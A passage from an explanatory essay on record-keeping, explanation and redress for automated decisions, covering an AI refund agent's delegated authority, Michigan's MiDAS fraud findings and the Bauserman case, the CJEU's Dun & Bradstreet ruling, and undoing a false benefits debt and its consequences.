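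| Principal | Missing | The head of customer service's delegation to the agent, and the board's to her |
| Human step | Missing | None required for this amount |
| Action | $120 paid | $120 paid |

The most serious gap is the missing link between the key and the principal. Suppose the agent's delegation from the head of customer service ended on 30 June, but nobody switched off the key. The log lines for a refund on 29 June and one on 3 July would look the same apart from the date, although the agent had authority for only the first.

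For the benefits office, the principal entry has to identify the official who holds the power and the section of the statute that grants it. If a statute treats a program's decision as an official's, the office still has to show that the statute covers that program. The entry for the human step should include what the officer saw, how long they spent and whether they changed anything. These details would distinguish a signature given after ten minutes with the payslips from one of Cigna's 1.2-second denials.

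The organisation has to save the output itself, since running the model again may give a different answer, or may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn that version. It should also record the requests that the gate refused, because a complaint may be about a refund that never came. The agent must not be able to edit these records.

Even a perfect record of one decision may not show why it was wrong, so *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) extends record-keeping to the whole process. Its framework begins with commissioning, where the records should show what problem the system was meant to address, what risks the organisation assessed and what it bought. It then covers the model's data, training and testing, followed by the system's deployment, use and consequences, and finally any audit and disclosure.

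This approach comes from English administrative law, in which judges mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was the best one. For example, a decision-maker must not consider irrelevant information. A judge can often check that from the inputs the designers chose and the data the system received, without understanding the model's internal workings. Robodebt supports the argument for this approach. Its arithmetic was easy to explain, but the explanation alone wouldn't have shown that averaging was unlawful, whereas the 2014 legal advice would have.

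Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything, because doing so threatens privacy and can bury useful facts. They want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. An auditor may want the chain of delegations, while the claimant mainly needs to see that the office has recorded earnings for weeks when she had none. The framework doesn't specify which records a particular system should keep, so a department could adopt it and still keep poor records.

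### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, software that had cost about $47 million. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records, going back up to six years. When an employer had reported pay for a whole quarter, the software could spread it evenly across the weeks, which produced the same false discrepancies as in Robodebt.

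MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally provided false information and why they had believed they were entitled to the money. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, or gave certain answers, the software issued a finding of fraud, and no official had to look at the case. Fraud requires intent, and failure to reply is very poor evidence of intent, especially when the person hadn't received the questionnaire. The agency sent many questionnaires to old addresses or to online accounts that claimants had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Its notices also didn't explain what the person had supposedly done. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but some had never seen the findings against them.

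The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment. With the original sum added, a $2,000 discrepancy became a $10,000 debt before interest. The agency collected by seizing tax refunds and taking money from wages.

The fully automatic findings stopped in 2015. When the agency later reviewed 40,195 of them, it reversed 85 per cent. It also reversed 44 per cent of another 22,589 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. Altogether it withdrew about 44,000 accusations and refunded about $21 million. These are error rates for findings of fraud, and even the lower one is appalling, though some of the people cleared had probably been overpaid through an honest mistake. The lower rate where staff were involved doesn't prove that they prevented errors, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

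Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the agency had taken, sued in September 2015. He and other claimants argued that taking their property without adequate notice or a hearing violated the Michigan constitution. The state replied that they had missed the six-month deadline for giving notice of a lawsuit, which it said ran from the fraud notices. An intermediate court agreed. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six months began when the agency took the money, so Bauserman's claim was in time. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the same court held by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for such a violation.

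That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. Some of the people accused had gone bankrupt in the meantime.

### The right to an explanation

Michigan's claimants could not contest accusations they couldn't understand. In the EU, people subject to a solely automated decision under one of Article 22's exceptions can generally demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the CJEU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

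A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit too weak. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her didn't help her understand the refusal, since it suggested that her credit was good. The judges held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step isn't enough.

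The judges suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. The benefits office could write, "If we had recorded no earnings for you between July and December, you would owe nothing." A claimant who was out of work in those months would see the mistake immediately. She would learn much less from a list of the factors in the calculation. However, this kind of explanation only helps her check the facts. She would not learn from it that the law forbids the office to average her pay, so somebody with legal knowledge also needs access to the calculation rule.

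Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did. The court ruled that a company can't use trade secrecy to refuse an explanation outright. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise, though the process can take a long time even when the dispute is about a €10 phone contract.

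The word "actually" also makes good records necessary. A company that has overwritten its scoring rules since the refusal can explain how the system works today, but not how it treated this customer.

### Undoing an action and its consequences

Officials can cancel a ledger entry or lift an account freeze. They can't give a customer back the week she had no access to her money, but they can compensate her for the charges she paid. If an agent publishes someone's medical file, or an agency wrongly detains someone, money may be owed, but it doesn't restore what the person lost. The remedy available for the same action can also change over time. A lender can easily correct a wrong loan refusal on Monday, but by Friday the house the applicant wanted to buy may have been sold to somebody else.

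A retailer that refunds the wrong customer can usually claim the money back, but English law gives a defence to someone who received it in good faith and changed their position because of it, for example by spending it on a holiday they wouldn't otherwise have taken.

Database engineers have a method for undoing a process that has already taken effect. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave each step of a long transaction a second step that cancels it. If a travel booking fails after the system has reserved a flight and a hotel, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. They accepted that other transactions might already have used the intermediate results, and their method does nothing about those transactions. That may be tolerable in a database, but most of the harm to a claimant can come from those later uses.

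Suppose the benefits office cancels the £1,400 debt after three months, when it has already made six deductions.

| What followed from the debt | Effect of cancelling the debt | What the office still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Six deductions of £50 | Prevents the seventh | Repay £300 |
| An overpayment marker on her file | None | Remove it and notify every body that received it |
| A refused hardship loan, because of the marker | None | Have the loan decided again without it |
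| £24 in bank charges for a missed bill | None | Compensate her |
| Eviction for rent arrears | None | Pay compensation, which won't return the flat |

The office can find these consequences only if each record identifies the earlier outputs on which the action relied. It can then start from the wrong debt and trace every action that relied on it, directly or through other actions. It shouldn't reverse all of them automatically. The refusal of the hardship loan may stand if her savings were too high anyway, so somebody has to decide the application again without the false debt. The search also covers only the office's own records, so the office will learn of bank charges or an eviction only if it asks her what happened.

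### Too late, or used by too few

Critics of after-the-fact review can cite nearly every case here. Bauserman waited more than eight years, Cigna expected few appeals, and few older Australians asked for a review of their aged care assessments. Suppose a benefits system creates 1,000 false debts, 50 claimants contest theirs and 40 win. The other 960 debts remain, and the people billed for them are likely to include those least able to fill in a form.

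This is a serious objection to relying on individual complaints, but it is weaker if one successful complaint makes the office examine every case with the same fault. If the records show that the claimant's debt came from version 6 of an averaging rule, the office can find and correct every debt from that version without waiting for 960 more letters. Michigan cleared most people through a mass review of this kind. Australia could have done the same when tribunal members began setting aside Robodebt debts. The law should therefore require agencies to look for similar cases by a deadline, because an agency that is collecting money has a reason to treat each defeat as an exception.

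The office can also make delay less harmful by postponing deductions until the review ends, so that a claimant with a false debt keeps her £300. If the debt turns out to be real, collecting £1,400 about 90 days later costs the office about £17 at 5 per cent interest. The cost is higher once debtors who disappear in that time are included, but a public body can bear it more easily than she can. The pause has to apply by default, because a pause that begins only on appeal doesn't help someone who never opened the letter. If the claimant doesn't answer, an official should try another way to reach her before anyone treats the debt as established.

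Some actions can't wait for the affected person to contest them. A hospital can't postpone urgent treatment until a patient has challenged the triage score, and a bank that delays every fraud freeze will lose customers' money to thieves. In those cases the organisation has to act first and review quickly, without waiting for a complaint. If nobody can undo the harm or compensate for it, and there is time to ask a person first, a hearing before the action is much better than a right of appeal afterwards.
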